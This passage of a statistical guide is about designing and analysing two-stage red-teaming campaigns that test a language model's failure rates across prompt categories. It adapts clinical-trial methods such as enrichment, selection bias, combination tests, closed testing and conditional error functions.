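Redrawing a category after seeing which prompts failed can inflate its failure rate. Suppose a category has three failures in 50 prompts, a rate of 6%, and the team looks for something the three have in common. It has recorded ten yes-or-no features of each prompt, such as whether the request is long or mentions a fictional character. Assume that none of the features affects the model and that each one splits the prompts at random into two groups of 25. Any one feature has a 23% chance of putting all three failures in the same group, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 93%. The team can then report a narrower category with three failures in 25 prompts, or 12%, without sending another prompt.

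Real searches consider many more borders than this. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, count the subgroups that a trial can form from just two measurements, such as age and blood pressure, with four cut points on each. Each cut point defines a group above it and a group below it, which makes 16 conditions. These conditions and their 120 possible pairs give up to 136 candidate subgroups. They also note that a more careful statistical model of the patients doesn't solve the problem, because the inflation comes from searching for the largest effect, not from how the model was fitted.

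Rewriting prompts after seeing which ones work has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study developers who try many instructions for a model, score them all on the same questions and report the best. They distinguish the winning instruction's score on those questions from the score to expect if the developers ran the whole search and then used its winner on new questions. In their experiments, the first score could overstate performance enough to change the decision about whether tuned instructions were better than the default. A red team that refines its fraud prompts against the model and then counts failures on the same prompts is reporting the first kind of score.

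### Why abandoned categories look safer than they are

The effects described so far raise measured failure rates, but shifting the budget toward bad results can also lower them. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (2017) for a wide class of sampling rules that meet two conditions. A higher average must never make an option less likely to get the next sample, and when an option isn't chosen, its results must not affect which other option is. After a fixed total number of samples, the expected value of each option's observed average is then at or below its true average.

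In an example from the paper, adapted to red-teaming, a model fails half the time in each of two categories, and the budget is three prompts. Each category gets one prompt, and the third goes to the category with more failures, or to the first if they are tied. Half the time, the first category starts with a failure, gets the third prompt, and ends with an average failure rate of 75%. A quarter of the time, neither category starts with a failure, so the first gets the third prompt and averages 25%. In the remaining quarter, only the second category starts with a failure, so it gets the third prompt and the first ends at 0%. The first category's overall average is 43.75%, below its true rate of 50%.

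If a category's estimated failure rate starts too high, the category gets more prompts, which move the estimate toward the true rate, but a category whose estimate starts too low may never get the prompts that would correct it. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a rule that always sampled the option with the highest current estimate still left a downward bias of about a fifth of a standard deviation after 1,000 rounds.

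The shared campaign has a sizeable downward bias when all 12 categories are truly at 2%. If the team pools both stages, the four selected categories finish at 2.2% on average, and the eight that it dropped finish at just under 1%. The average over all 12 is about 1.4%. Yet the campaign as a whole should produce 48 failures in 2,400 prompts, which is exactly 2%. The difference arises because an average over categories gives a dropped category with 50 prompts the same weight as a selected one with 500. Shin and colleagues express the bias for any one option as

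bias = −(covariance of observed rate and number of samples) ÷ (average number of samples)

The covariance is positive when categories with higher observed rates get more prompts, which is what enrichment is for, so the bias is negative.

A team might average the 12 category rates to estimate an overall failure rate. If several categories have similar true rates, including the stage-two prompts in that average would make the model look safer than it is. Using only the stage-one prompts avoids this bias because every category got 50 prompts regardless of its results, but with only 600 prompts the standard error is larger, about 0.57 percentage points when the true rate is 2%.

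### Which bias wins for the reported leader

For the category that the team reports as the worst, the net bias is upward. The stage-one leader averages 2.84 failures in its first 50 prompts, when its true rate of 2% would give it 1. In stage two it adds an average of 9 failures in 450 prompts, which matches the true rate. Its pooled rate averages 11.84 in 500, or 2.4%, because the new prompts dilute the 1.84 extra failures without cancelling them. If the team instead reports whichever of the four finalists ends with the highest pooled rate, the average is even higher.

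The leader's rate is too high even though each category's rate is too low on average. Nie and colleagues explain that this happens because different options lead in different runs. Suppose the team repeated the whole campaign many times and followed the fraud category. Fraud would occasionally lead, with an inflated rate, but much more often the team would drop it after a low start, and those low results would outweigh the high ones. A report on whichever category came out worst contains only the inflated results.

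The direction of the bias is less obvious when a program decides after every prompt where to send the next one and when to stop. Shin and colleagues show that choosing where to sample tends to push averages down, while choosing when to stop and which option to report tends to push them up, so the net bias can go either way. They also studied lil'UCB, a standard algorithm for finding the best of several options, which stops when one option has received far more samples than all the others combined. They show that the average of the option it reports is biased upward, whatever the number of options and their true values. They left open whether this holds for similar algorithms.

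The upward bias reverses for the categories a team drops, so they tend to be less safe than they look. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show this with a company that tests versions of an online service and keeps those whose average revenue crosses a limit. The observed averages are too high over all possible outcomes but too low among the discarded versions, because a version is more likely to be discarded if its sample came out badly. The eight dropped categories in the shared campaign have the same bias, with a true failure rate of 2% and an observed rate of about 1%.

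### Medicine's record on subgroup claims

Clinical researchers have been making claims about subgroups for much longer than red teams have, and most of those claims have weak support. The best-known warning comes from *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988), which reports a trial of heart-attack treatments in 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 9.4% of those assigned to aspirin had died of vascular causes, against 11.8% of those assigned to a placebo. This 23% reduction in the odds of death is far larger than chance would explain.

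The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. For those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to increase the odds of death by 9%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, while for everyone else it reduced them by 28%. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* reports that the editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of subgroup results, and the investigators agreed on condition that the first line compared birth signs. The zodiac has twelve signs, the same as the number of categories in the shared campaign. Gemini and Libra aren't next to each other in the zodiac, so the grouping makes sense only if someone chose it after seeing the results.

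The star-sign difference is easy to dismiss because nobody believes in it. The trial also found no apparent benefit from aspirin in patients with diabetes or in those who had already had a heart attack. These differences were about as large as the astrological one, but a doctor could have found a plausible reason for either. The ISIS-2 group argued against both, partly because a non-significant result in another trial pointed the opposite way for diabetics, and partly because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks among patients who had already had one (38 of 1,454, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo). They advised giving the overall result more weight than the subgroup's own data when there is little evidence that subgroups really differ. Both findings were false negatives, because aspirin works in these patients but seemed not to. The closest parallel in red-teaming is a category that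 looks safe because few of its prompts happened to fail.

*Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) examined 64 randomised trials that claimed subgroup differences in their abstracts, 117 claims in all. Only 46 of the claims, or 39%, had a statistically significant interaction test, which checks whether the treatment effect differs between subgroups by more than chance would produce. A result that is significant in one subgroup and not in another doesn't establish such a difference. Of the 46 supported claims, 13 concerned subgroups the investigators had specified in advance, and only one was adjusted for the number of tests.

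Later researchers tried to corroborate five of the 46 claims, and none found a significant subgroup effect. Where they pooled several trials, the estimated differences shrank toward zero, as the winner's curse would predict. Five attempts are too few to establish how often subgroup claims are wrong. Even if half of the 46 claims could be corroborated, all five attempts would fail about 3% of the time, and some of the later studies may have had too few patients to detect a real difference. It may be more telling that nobody had published a direct attempt to check the other 41 claims.

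## Planning a two-stage campaign

The simplest protection against the winner's curse is to choose categories using one set of prompts and test them on another. To plan such a campaign, a team decides how many prompts to use in stage one, writes the rule for choosing which categories advance to stage two, and decides how to divide the remaining prompts. It then simulates the plan before sending any prompts, because these choices affect one another and a reasonable-sounding plan can do worse than no enrichment.

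### What enrichment gains and costs

Suppose one category in the shared campaign has a true failure rate of 5% and the other eleven are exactly at the 2% threshold. The team wants to find the 5% category and show that its failure rate exceeds the threshold.

Without enrichment, the team sends 200 prompts to every category and runs 12 tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% or less, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving each test a false-alarm probability of about 0.42%. A category then needs at least 11 failures in 200 prompts to be flagged. The weak category averages 10 failures and has a 42% chance of reaching 11.

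In the enriched plan, the weak category has a 0.74 probability of finishing among the top four after 50 prompts, if the team breaks ties by lot. If it does, it gets 450 fresh prompts. The team now runs only four tests, so each can have a false-alarm probability of 1.25%, which sets the threshold at 17 failures in 450. The weak category reaches that threshold with probability 0.91, so the plan's overall probability of detecting it is 0.74 × 0.91 = 0.67.

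Most of the improvement comes from the extra prompts. Even if the team divided its 5% significance level by 12 in stage two, the threshold would be 19 failures and the overall probability of detection would be 0.59. Dividing by four is valid because the team did not use the stage-two prompts to select the categories. The comparison slightly understates how well the even split performs, because failures come in whole numbers and the 11-failure threshold is therefore stricter than necessary. Without that rounding, the even split would detect the weak category about 46% of the time.

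The drawback is that the team drops the true weak spot about a quarter of the time (26%). A category with a 5% failure rate averages only 2.5 failures in 50 prompts, and 28% of the time it has one or none. It almost never advances to the second stage with no failures, and with one it advances about one time in four, by winning a tie. The team can't tell from the results that it has dropped the weak spot.

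The balance between gain and cost depends on how bad the weak category is:

| True rate of the weak category | Even split detects it | Enriched plan selects it | Enriched plan selects and confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 63% | 40% |
| 5% | 42% | 74% | 67% |
| 8% | 93% | 92% | 92% |

At 8%, 200 prompts are already enough, so enrichment only adds the risk of dropping the category. The method is most useful for moderate weaknesses that an even split would probably miss.

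### How large to make stage one

A larger stage one makes the selection more reliable but leaves fewer prompts for the final tests. With the total fixed at 2,400 prompts and four finalists, the figures for the 5% category are:

| Stage-one prompts per category | Stage-two prompts per finalist | Selected | Confirmed once selected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 525 | 63% | 95% | 59% |
| 50 | 450 | 74% | 91% | 67% |
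| 75 | 375 | 81% | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 300 | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| 150 | 150 | 92% | 48% | 44% |

The overall figure barely changes between 50 and 75 stage-one prompts per category. There is a good case for 75, because a category dropped after stage one usually gets no further attention. A finalist that narrowly fails its test still has 375 prompts behind its estimated failure rate, so the team can see that the rate is high. The plan keeps most of its advantage over the even split at 100 prompts per category, which uses half the budget, but loses almost all of it at 150, which uses three-quarters.

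A similar warning about trials appears in the E20 draft, which the FDA published for the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body that aligns drug rules across countries. An interim analysis done too early can produce highly variable estimates and lead to choosing the worse of two doses. The draft recommends that sponsors, the companies or institutions running trials, calculate the probability of choosing the better option when they set the timing. The "selected" column gives the equivalent probability for a red team. These figures assume a 2% threshold, and at much lower rates stage one may produce too few failures to guide the selection.

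### Which categories to take forward

Instead of taking the four worst categories, a team could take only the worst, every category above a cut-off, or every category within some margin of the worst. The next table compares these rules, again with one category at 5%, eleven at 2% and 50 prompts per category in stage one. The finalists share the 1,800 stage-two prompts equally, and the Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of finalists.

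| Selection rule | Weak category selected | Selected and confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single worst | 40% | 40% |
| Two worst | 56% | 56% |
| Four worst | 74% | 67% |
| Six worst | 84% | 62% |
| Two or more failures | 72% | 64% |
| Three or more failures | 46% | 45% |
| Within one failure of the worst | 75% | 63% |

The single-worst rule does slightly worse than no enrichment. It puts all 1,800 prompts into one category, which is far more than the test needs, and that category is the wrong one 60% of the time. It also misses every weak spot after the first.

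Advancing a fixed number of categories to the second stage makes the budget easy to plan, since each category's sample size is known in advance. The drawback is that the number stays the same whatever the first-stage results are. If six categories are truly weak, a four-category rule drops at least two of them, and if none are, it still uses 1,800 prompts on the four that looked worst by chance.

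With a cut-off, each category qualifies on its own failure count, so one weak category can't push out another. The team can also stop early if nothing qualifies. When the model fails on 2% of prompts in all 12 categories, a cut-off of three failures selects nothing 38% of the time. But the number of finalists is unpredictable. A cut-off of two failures selects 3.6 categories on average in the example, but if the prompts were harder and the model failed on 6% of them in every category, about ten of the 12 would qualify. Each would then get around 180 prompts, fewer than in an even split.

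The margin rule adjusts to the general level of failures, but one category with a very high failure rate can keep the others from qualifying. Suppose one category fails 20% of the time, another 5% and the remaining ten 2%. The worst category will have about ten failures in stage one, and the 5% category will come within one failure of that only about 3% of the time. The four-worst rule would keep the 5% category 68% of the time. The margin rule also lets many categories through when counts are low. If the highest count is two, every category with at least one failure qualifies, often seven or eight of them.

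For a campaign of this size, the four-worst rule seems the best default, perhaps with the added condition that a finalist must have at least two failures. The rule also needs a way to break ties for the last finalist place. When all 12 categories have a 2% failure rate, fourth and fifth place have the same number of failures about 76% of the time. A tester who settles these ties by judgement will be choosing a finalist in most campaigns, so the written rule should specify either drawing lots or an order of priority, such as severity of harm.

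### Keeping some prompts in every category

All of these rules cut a category off completely if it misses the selection by one failure. Soft reallocation moves the budget gradually instead. In the two-subgroup design by Shao and colleagues, the investigators choose the share p of patients from the first subgroup that maximises

(average effect in the enrolled mix ÷ its standard deviation) − λ × divergence

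where

divergence = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here q is the subgroup's share at the start of the trial. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when p equals q and grows as the mix moves away from its starting point. The investigators fix λ in advance. If λ is zero, they enrich as far as the estimated effects suggest, while a large λ keeps enrolment close to the original mix.

The paper tests this on simulated trials of 1,000 patients in two subgroups of equal size, with half the patients enrolled before the interim analysis. The table shows how often each design produced a positive result with the false-positive rate capped at 5%. Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the outcome.

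| Design | No effect in either subgroup | Effects of 0.10 and 0.15 | Effects of 0 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment | 4.2% | 62.3% | 92.7% |
| Soft, λ = 0.21 | 4.5% | 62.7% | 98.8% |
| Soft, λ = 0.50 | 4.8% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Soft, λ = 1 | 5.3% | 63.0% | 96.8% |
| Pick-the-winner | 7.1% | 64.1% | 98.8% |

According to the abstract, the method improves power over conventional enrichment, but in these figures its power is roughly level with pick-the-winner's. The two aren't strictly comparable, because pick-the-winner had a false positive rate of 7.1%, which may account for some of its power. The differences in the middle column are close to the simulation error, which is up to 1.1 percentage points. The soft design also hardly enriches in that case, because with λ at 0.50 its ideal mix is 49% from one subgroup and 51% from the other.

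The penalty's clearer benefit is stability. When the two effects were close, the standard deviation of the enrolled share across simulated trials was 24 percentage points without a penalty and 7.5 points with λ at 0.21. A red team that used the penalty would similarly spend its budget on much the same categories each time it repeated its campaign.

Red teams should borrow the clinical trial's method for allocating samples, but test each category separately at the end. The trial's final test checks whether the treatment works on average across the patients enrolled. For a red team, the same test would show that the failure rate exceeds 2% across the mix of prompts it happened to send, which doesn't identify a weak category.

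For a continuous trait such as age, Shao and colleagues derive a rule that multiplies each starting share by e^(score/λ). The same rule can divide prompts between categories, with the observed failure rate as the score. Suppose the team sets λ so that each extra failure doubles a category's share, and the 12 categories have 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 failures in stage one. Of the 1,800 stage-two prompts, the category with four failures gets about 655, the one with three gets 327, those with two get 164 each, those with one get 82 each, and those with none get 41 each. Every category still gets some prompts, but only the four with at least two failures get more than the 150 each would get in an even split.

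A cruder version may suit most teams better. The team keeps its four finalists but gives them 350 prompts each instead of 450, which leaves 50 more for each of the eight other categories. The chance of selecting and confirming the category with a 5% failure rate falls from 67% to 62%. But if the team has dropped that category, it has a 46% chance of showing three or more failures in its 50 extra prompts. That would be a lead for the next campaign rather than a finding, because there is also a 44% chance that at least one of the seven dropped categories with a 2% failure rate does the same. Whether the chance of a lead is worth five percentage points of power depends on whether the team will run another campaign.

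### Giving some categories more weight

The comparisons so far treat every weak spot as equally worth finding. Trial designers often care about how many patients a finding would affect, and Shao and colleagues mention effect size multiplied by prevalence as one common way to choose a subgroup. (Prevalence is a subgroup's share of the patient population.)

Ballarini, Burnett and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing subgroup selection in two‐stage adaptive enrichment and umbrella designs*, build prevalence into the whole design. Their trial has two subgroups that don't overlap, and they give each possible outcome a value, or utility:

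utility = w × (1 if the trial shows an effect in subgroup 1, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × (1 if it shows an effect in subgroup 2, otherwise 0)

The weight w is the proportion of patients in subgroup 1. If that is 70%, a trial scores 0.7 for showing that the drug works in subgroup 1, 0.3 for showing that it works in the other subgroup, and 1 for showing both.

The investigators also need a prior distribution, which describes how large they expect each effect to be and how closely they expect the two effects to be related. They then work backwards to find the design with the highest expected utility. They find the best second stage for each possible set of interim results, then the best first stage, assuming the best second stage will follow. This search determines when the interim analysis happens, how many patients come from each subgroup at each stage, and how the two tests share the permitted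 error rate. The final tests are conventional, with controlled error rates, so a badly chosen prior makes the trial less efficient but doesn't produce extra false positives.

Ballarini and colleagues use a subgroup's prevalence to determine how much a finding is worth, but they assume that investigators can recruit from each subgroup at any rate they choose. That assumption is often unrealistic for rare types of patient, but it fits prompts quite well.

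An even split of prompts between finalists is better unless one category is much more important than the other. Suppose a team has 600 prompts left for two categories, both with a true failure rate of 5%, and allows each test a 2.5% false-alarm probability. With 300 prompts per category, it confirms each one with probability 0.82. With 450 for the first and 150 for the second, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.48. The uneven split has the higher expected utility only if the first category carries more than about 74% of the weight.

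Red teams should think before copying prevalence as the weight. If they use each category's share of real harmful requests, fraud will probably count for much more than biological weapons, because people ask about it far more often. Multiplying that share by the severity of a breach would give a weight closer to what most developers care about. Ballarini and colleagues say that the utility should reflect the relative importance of the outcomes, and that different parties may want different utilities. They also point out a flaw in their formula, which rewards a trial for declaring an effect even where the true effect is tiny or negative. They suggest counting a result only if the true effect exceeds a meaningful minimum. A red team could do the same in its simulations by giving no credit for flagging a category whose true rate is 2.1%.

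### What the E20 draft asks for

The FDA draft has a section on trials that select their population partway through, and most of its requests apply to red-teaming too. The sponsor should specify in advance the candidate populations, the decisions it will make at the interim analysis, the rule it expects to follow and how it will analyse each possible outcome. It should have a scientific reason, from earlier trials or from biology, to expect that one population may benefit more. It should justify any cut-off on a continuous measure that it uses to define a subgroup. It should also plan what happens to patients from a population that it stops enrolling.

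The draft generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid even if the investigators depart from the selection rule, because interim results can raise concerns that nobody anticipated. A red team that tests only on fresh prompts can replace the fourth finalist after stage one with a category whose single failure was unusually dangerous, and the stage-two tests will still be valid. However, the selection probabilities it calculated beforehand will no longer apply, so it should record the change and the reason.

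Under the draft, a trial that keeps enrolling everyone should collect enough data on patients outside the targeted subgroup to show that they benefit too. A good average isn't enough, because all of the benefit might come from the subgroup. Similarly, a team that wants to call a model safe across all 12 categories needs enough data on the categories it didn't target to show that the model is safe there too.

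The draft also warns about people learning the interim results. Investigators who know which group is doing well may start to recruit different patients or assess them differently, and no later analysis can correct for that. In red-teaming, a prompt writer who hears that fraud is a finalist may put more effort into the fraud prompts. The team can avoid this by writing all 500 prompts for each category before stage one and not telling human reviewers which categories were selected.

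Pharmaceutical companies and trade associations praised the draft ICH E20 guideline overall but complained that it requires more justification for adaptive designs than for conventional ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The complaint has less force in red-teaming, where the main extra work is a simulation that a laptop can run in seconds.

E20 still appears to be a draft. ICH members endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and in May 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft that was "not for implementation". Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, reports in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* that the final guideline ICH adopted at its June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice. At its November 2026 meeting, ICH adopted a guideline on the stability of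 medicines in storage, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. That article doesn't mention E20, so it leaves open whether ICH adopted E20 at the same meeting.

### Simulating the plan

The probabilities in this section come from the binomial formula, which works because the example is simple. Real campaigns have prompts that share templates, judges that make mistakes and categories with many different failure rates, so the team should simulate its plan. The team assumes a true failure rate for each category, simulates the stage-one results, applies the written selection rule (including the rule for ties), simulates the stage-two results and runs the tests. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the plan selected the weak categories, how often it confirmed them and how often it led to a false claim. With that many repetitions,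 the standard error of each percentage is at most half a percentage point.

The FDA draft recommends simulations that cover the plausible range of assumptions and include a benchmark, such as a design that doesn't adapt. For a red team the benchmark is the even split. Without it, the team in the earlier example wouldn't discover that its single-worst rule wasted effort. The simulations should include a campaign with every category exactly at the threshold, to measure the false-claim rate, and campaigns with one weak category, several weak categories, and one extreme category alongside a moderate one. The draft also recommends looking beyond averages. A cut-off rule that selects 3.6 categories on average may sometimes select eight, and the team needs to know whether it would still have enough prompts.

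If the prompts share templates, the simulation should draw results by template, or the estimated false-claim rate will be too low. It should also include the judge's estimated false-positive rate, because false positives alone can push a category over the threshold. If the plan produces too many false claims in the simulation, the team can write more templates, add human checks or raise the number of failures it requires, and run the simulation again.

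## Testing the selected categories

At the end of stage two, the team in the shared campaign has 450 new results for each of the four selected categories. Category A has the most failures, 18, and the team wants to know whether it can call category A a weak spot. The test must account for the team having four chances to make a false claim, and for it having selected these categories because they looked bad in stage one. Several tests do this, and they differ in how much stage-one data they use, how far the team may depart from its plan, and which kind of error they limit.

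### Testing on stage-two prompts alone

If category A's failure rate were exactly 2%, 450 independent prompts would produce 18 or more failures with probability 0.0049. The Bonferroni correction for four tests multiplies this by four, which gives 0.0195. This is below 5%, so category A passes. Any finalist with at least 17 failures would also pass.

This calculation uses no data from stage one, so it doesn't matter why the team picked category A, and correcting for the four finalists is enough. Multiplying by 12 instead would give 0.058, and category A would fail.

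This calculation, like every test below, assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 450 prompts came from 225 templates with a design effect of 1.2, they would be equivalent to about 375 independent prompts with 15 failures, and the corrected p-value would be about 0.04. With ten prompts per template and a design effect of 2.8, they would be equivalent to about 161 independent prompts with six failures, and the p-value would be about 0.1 even before any correction.

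The stage-two-only test ignores category A's four failures in 50 stage-one prompts, which are evidence too. But the team can't simply pool the stages and test 22 failures in 500 prompts, because the resulting p-value of 0.0006 doesn't account for category A reaching stage two only because its stage-one count was high.

### Combining the p-values from both stages

A combination test keeps the two stages separate. The team calculates a p-value for each stage and merges them with a formula that it chose before the campaign. Jobjörnsson, Schaak and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs*, use the inverse-normal formula, which is common in clinical trials:

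combined p = 1 − Φ(w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula converts each stage's p-value into a z-score, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, so smaller p-values give larger z-scores. The squares of the weights w₁ and w₂ must add up to 1. A natural choice for each weight is the square root of that stage's share of the prompts, which is √(50/500) = 0.316 for stage one and √(450/500) = 0.949 for stage two.

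Category A's stage-one p-value is 0.0178, which gives a z-score of 2.10. Its stage-two p-value is 0.0049, which gives 2.59. The weighted sum is 0.316 × 2.10 + 0.949 × 2.59 = 3.12, and the combined p-value is 0.0009.

The formula is valid because stage two uses new prompts. If category A's true rate is 2%, its stage-two p-value behaves the same way regardless of what the team saw in stage one or decided to do afterward. P-values from failure counts tend to be slightly too large because counts are whole numbers. According to *Optimal monotone conditional error functions* (2024), this causes no extra false claims as long as stronger evidence in stage one never makes the stage-two requirement harder to meet. The inverse-normal formula satisfies this condition.

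### Closed testing across the 12 categories

The p-value of 0.0009 would be correct if category A had been the only candidate. To account for all 12, the team can use closed testing. For every group of categories that contains category A, the team tests the null hypothesis that no category in the group exceeds 2%. This is called an intersection hypothesis because it holds only if every individual null hypothesis in the group holds. The team may call category A a weak spot only if it rejects every such intersection hypothesis at the 5% level.

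Suppose that seven of the 12 categories really are at or below 2%. The null hypothesis for that group of seven is then true. The team can't make a false claim about any of the seven without first rejecting that hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument applies however many categories are at or below 2%, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%.

With Bonferroni corrections, the test of one group goes as follows:

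1. Take the smallest stage-one p-value in the group and multiply it by the number of categories in the group.
2. Take the smallest stage-two p-value among the finalists in the group and multiply it by the number of finalists in the group.
3. Combine the two results with the inverse-normal formula.
4. Reject the group's null hypothesis if the combined p-value is 5% or less.

Step 2 can leave out the categories the team dropped. If no category in the group exceeds 2%, no finalist in the group does either, so a test of the finalists is also a test of the group. In *Adaptive enrichment trials*, Burnett and Jennison (2020) use the same reasoning for a trial that continues with only one subgroup, and show that the error rate stays within its limit whatever rule the investigators use to decide on enrichment.

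Category A belongs to 2,048 groups. Four of them show the pattern:

| Group | Stage-one p-value | Stage-two p-value | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A alone | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |
| Category A and the eight dropped categories | 0.160 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| The four finalists | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| All 12 categories | 0.213 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The group of all 12 categories is the hardest to reject because category A leads at both stages. The smallest p-value in each group is always category A's, so adding other categories only increases the number by which the team multiplies it. Once the team has rejected the null hypothesis for all 12, it can skip the other 2,047 groups. Category A passes with a corrected p-value of 0.014. If another category had led at one of the stages, the hardest group might have been one without that leader, and the team would have had to check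 more groups.

### What the stage-one data add

Including the stage-one results lowers category A's corrected p-value from 0.0195 to 0.014, but the combination test still requires 17 failures in stage two. It would have required 16 if stage one had found five failures in category A instead of four.

The gain is small partly because stage one supplied only a tenth of category A's prompts. *Adaptive clinical trials with subgroup selection* (Stallard, Friede and Parsons, 2012) found something similar even when the stages were equal in size. In simulated trials of a drug that worked in only one subgroup, moving recruitment to that subgroup increased power considerably, and including the first-stage data then added relatively little.

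The combination test can be worse than using stage two alone for a finalist with a weaker first stage. Suppose a finalist had two failures in 50, for a p-value of 0.264. In a group with three other categories that did no better, the Bonferroni correction gives 4 × 0.264, which is more than 1, so the stage-one p-value becomes 1. The corresponding z-score is minus infinity, so no number of stage-two failures can make the combined result significant, and a team could run the whole campaign before noticing this.

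An easy fix is to use the Šidák correction. *Closed Testing Principle in Adaptive Designs* (Wassmer, 2022) explains that the team can choose how it tests each group, and lists this correction as an option. It replaces k × p with 1 − (1 − p)^k, which never quite reaches 1, and it is valid if the categories' results are independent. If the stage-one failure counts were 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, a finalist with two failures might need 18 in stage two, one more than the stage-two-only test requires.

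Wassmer also warns that a closed test can reject the null hypothesis for the whole set without rejecting it for any single member. A red team would then have evidence that at least one category exceeds 2%, but couldn't say which.

The main attraction of a combination test is that the team can change the design between stages. According to Wassmer, it can change the sample size, the allocation, the test statistic and the selected population without fixing the rules for these changes in advance. Jobjörnsson and colleagues add that the decision can draw on information from outside the experiment, so a red team could select a category for stage two because of an incident reported elsewhere. The team must still fix the list of categories, the combination formula and the weights beforehand. If it later gives category A 900 prompts instead of 450, it must keep the original weights, even though each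 stage-two prompt then counts for less than planned.

This freedom can reduce statistical power. In one set of simulations by Jobjörnsson and colleagues, a two-stage experiment that carried both of its treatments forward had less power than a single-stage experiment of the same size. The two-stage design did better only when it dropped the weaker treatment and assigned its participants to the stronger one. A red team that expects to keep most of its categories therefore has little reason to use a combination test.

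Regulators have accepted this kind of analysis. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline on reporting adaptive trials, describes a four-arm trial of the drug crofelemer in which the investigators selected a dose after the first stage. They combined the p-values from the two stages with the inverse-normal formula and used closed testing. They had agreed on this method during a formal review of the protocol.

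### Changing a plan that had only one stage

A team may also want to enrich when it hadn't planned to. Suppose it intended to run 200 prompts in each category, with a threshold of 11 failures for each. After 50 prompts per category, it sees four failures in category A and wants to concentrate the rest of its budget on the worst categories.

The team can change the rest of its plan by using a conditional error function, which gives the probability that the original plan would still lead to a false claim, given the results so far. Under the original plan, category A needed seven more failures in its remaining 150 prompts. If its true failure rate is 2%, the probability of that is 3.2%. The team may therefore replace the rest of the plan with any test on new prompts that has at most a 3.2% chance of a false claim. If it gives category A 450 new prompts, the threshold is 16 failures, and category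 A passes it with 18.

The allowance depends heavily on the stage-one count:

| Failures in the first 50 prompts | Remaining error allowance | Failures needed in 450 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 22 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.34% | 19 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 17 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 16 |

The average of the allowance over all possible results of the first 50 prompts equals the original plan's error rate, which is about 0.25% per category, or at most 3% for all 12. A new plan that never exceeds the allowance therefore can't exceed the original error rate on average. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design* (2025) gives a short formal proof.

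Ballarini and colleagues use the same approach in their two-subgroup trials. They define a reference design in which each subgroup's share of patients stays fixed. At the interim analysis, they calculate the remaining allowance for each subgroup and for the intersection of the two. If they change the shares, they test only the second-stage patients, using those allowances as the significance levels.

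The method needs no planned interim analysis, so it became useful when the pandemic disrupted ongoing trials. *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) explains that if a trial has a single final analysis, investigators can change the trial at any point before it, although adding unplanned interim analyses generally reduces power somewhat. *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) notes that they can make such changes in response to information from inside or outside the trial.

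The team must have a written original plan. Without one, it could look at the results, invent a plan that would have left category A a generous allowance, and then claim to be modifying that plan. The FDA draft doesn't cover trials with unplanned changes, so a drug company that relied on this method would be outside its advice even if the mathematics were sound. A red team has no regulator to satisfy, but it should still disclose that it changed its plan.

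### Two meanings of a 5% error rate

Combination tests and conditional error functions limit the probability of a false claim averaged over all the selections that a campaign might have made. Gao, Ye and Zhao (2026), in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials*, a paper from July 2026, call this the marginal error rate. They compare it with the selection-conditional error rate, which is the probability of a false claim among repetitions in which the same hypotheses were selected. (Despite its name, the conditional error function protects only the marginal rate.)

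The two rates are related by a weighted average:

marginal error rate = sum over all selections of (probability of the selection × error rate given that selection)

A method that keeps the error rate at or below 5% for every selection also keeps the average at or below 5%. But a method can keep the average below 5% and still have a high error rate for a rare selection. In an example from the paper, one selection happens 99% of the time and has an error rate of 4%, while another happens 1% of the time and has an error rate of 50%. The average is 4.46%.

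Gao and colleagues show that the difference can be large in a realistic design. They simulate a trial of five treatments and a control, with 100 patients per group. One treatment improves the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation, three have no effect, and one is very slightly harmful. The treatment with the best stage-one result goes on to stage two, where it is compared with a new control group, again with 100 patients per group.

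The effective treatment is selected 89% of the time, and one of the three useless treatments is selected about 9% of the time. When a useless treatment is selected, the closed combination test gives a false positive in 9.4% of cases, nearly twice the nominal 5%. The marginal error rate in this simulation is only about 1%, because useless treatments are seldom selected. If none of the five treatments has any effect, the marginal rate is 5%, as designed.

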